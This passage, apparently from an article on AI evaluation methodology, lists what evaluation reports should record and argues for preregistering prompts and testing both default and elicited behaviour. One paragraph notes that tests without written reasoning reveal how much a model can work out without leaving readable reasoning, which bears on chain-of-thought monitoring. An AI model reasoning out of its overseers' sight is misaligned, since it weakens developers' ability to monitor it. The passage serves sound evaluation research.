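|---|---|
| The exact prompt, including any system message, template and pre-filled text | Ending with "Answer:" can make a model answer before it reasons |
| The exemplars, with their number and length in tokens | Ten exemplars took Qwen3.5-397B from 0.0% to 90.6% |
| Average output tokens, including thinking | This shows whether the model probably reasoned, and what the score cost |
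| The token limit and any effort setting | Qwen3-32B needed at least 512 tokens before thinking helped with rotations |
| The shares of replies cut off and unparsed | These replies say little about whether the model could solve the problem |
| The rule for extracting answers | Llama scored 10.6% or 78.0% on the same replies |

For tests without written reasoning, the record should also state what share of replies contained reasoning anyway and how the researchers scored those replies. For open models, it should name the host or the software that ran the model.

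Most of this takes little extra work, because the test software already handles the prompt, the limit and the replies. Duchnowski et al. show how to report failures more clearly by separately counting replies that the program couldn't parse, solutions that broke the rules of the problem, and valid solutions that weren't the best possible. Publishing the replies, as Sprague et al. and Sypherd et al. did, helps even more, since other researchers can then apply a different extraction rule.

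Evaluators should also settle the prompt and the extraction rule before they see the main results. Otherwise they might keep adjusting both until a favoured model's score looks right. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance and reporting it afterwards.

### Testing what users get

One reasonable objection is that most people never add exemplars or tell a model not to reason, so the test that matters to them is one of its default output. A company choosing an assistant for its customers has little use for a score that depends on ten carefully formatted exemplars.

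That is a good reason to test the default, but not to treat the result as a measure of ability. AISI points out that malicious users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, so a safety evaluator who tested only bare questions could miss what a skilled user would get from the same model. Tests without written reasoning help show how much a model can work out without leaving anything to read, which matters to developers who may want to monitor it by reading its chain of thought.

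A default test also has to match what users experience. They might use the model through an app whose system message and effort setting can change its replies. They also read the whole reply, so they can understand a correct answer that a grading program would miss.
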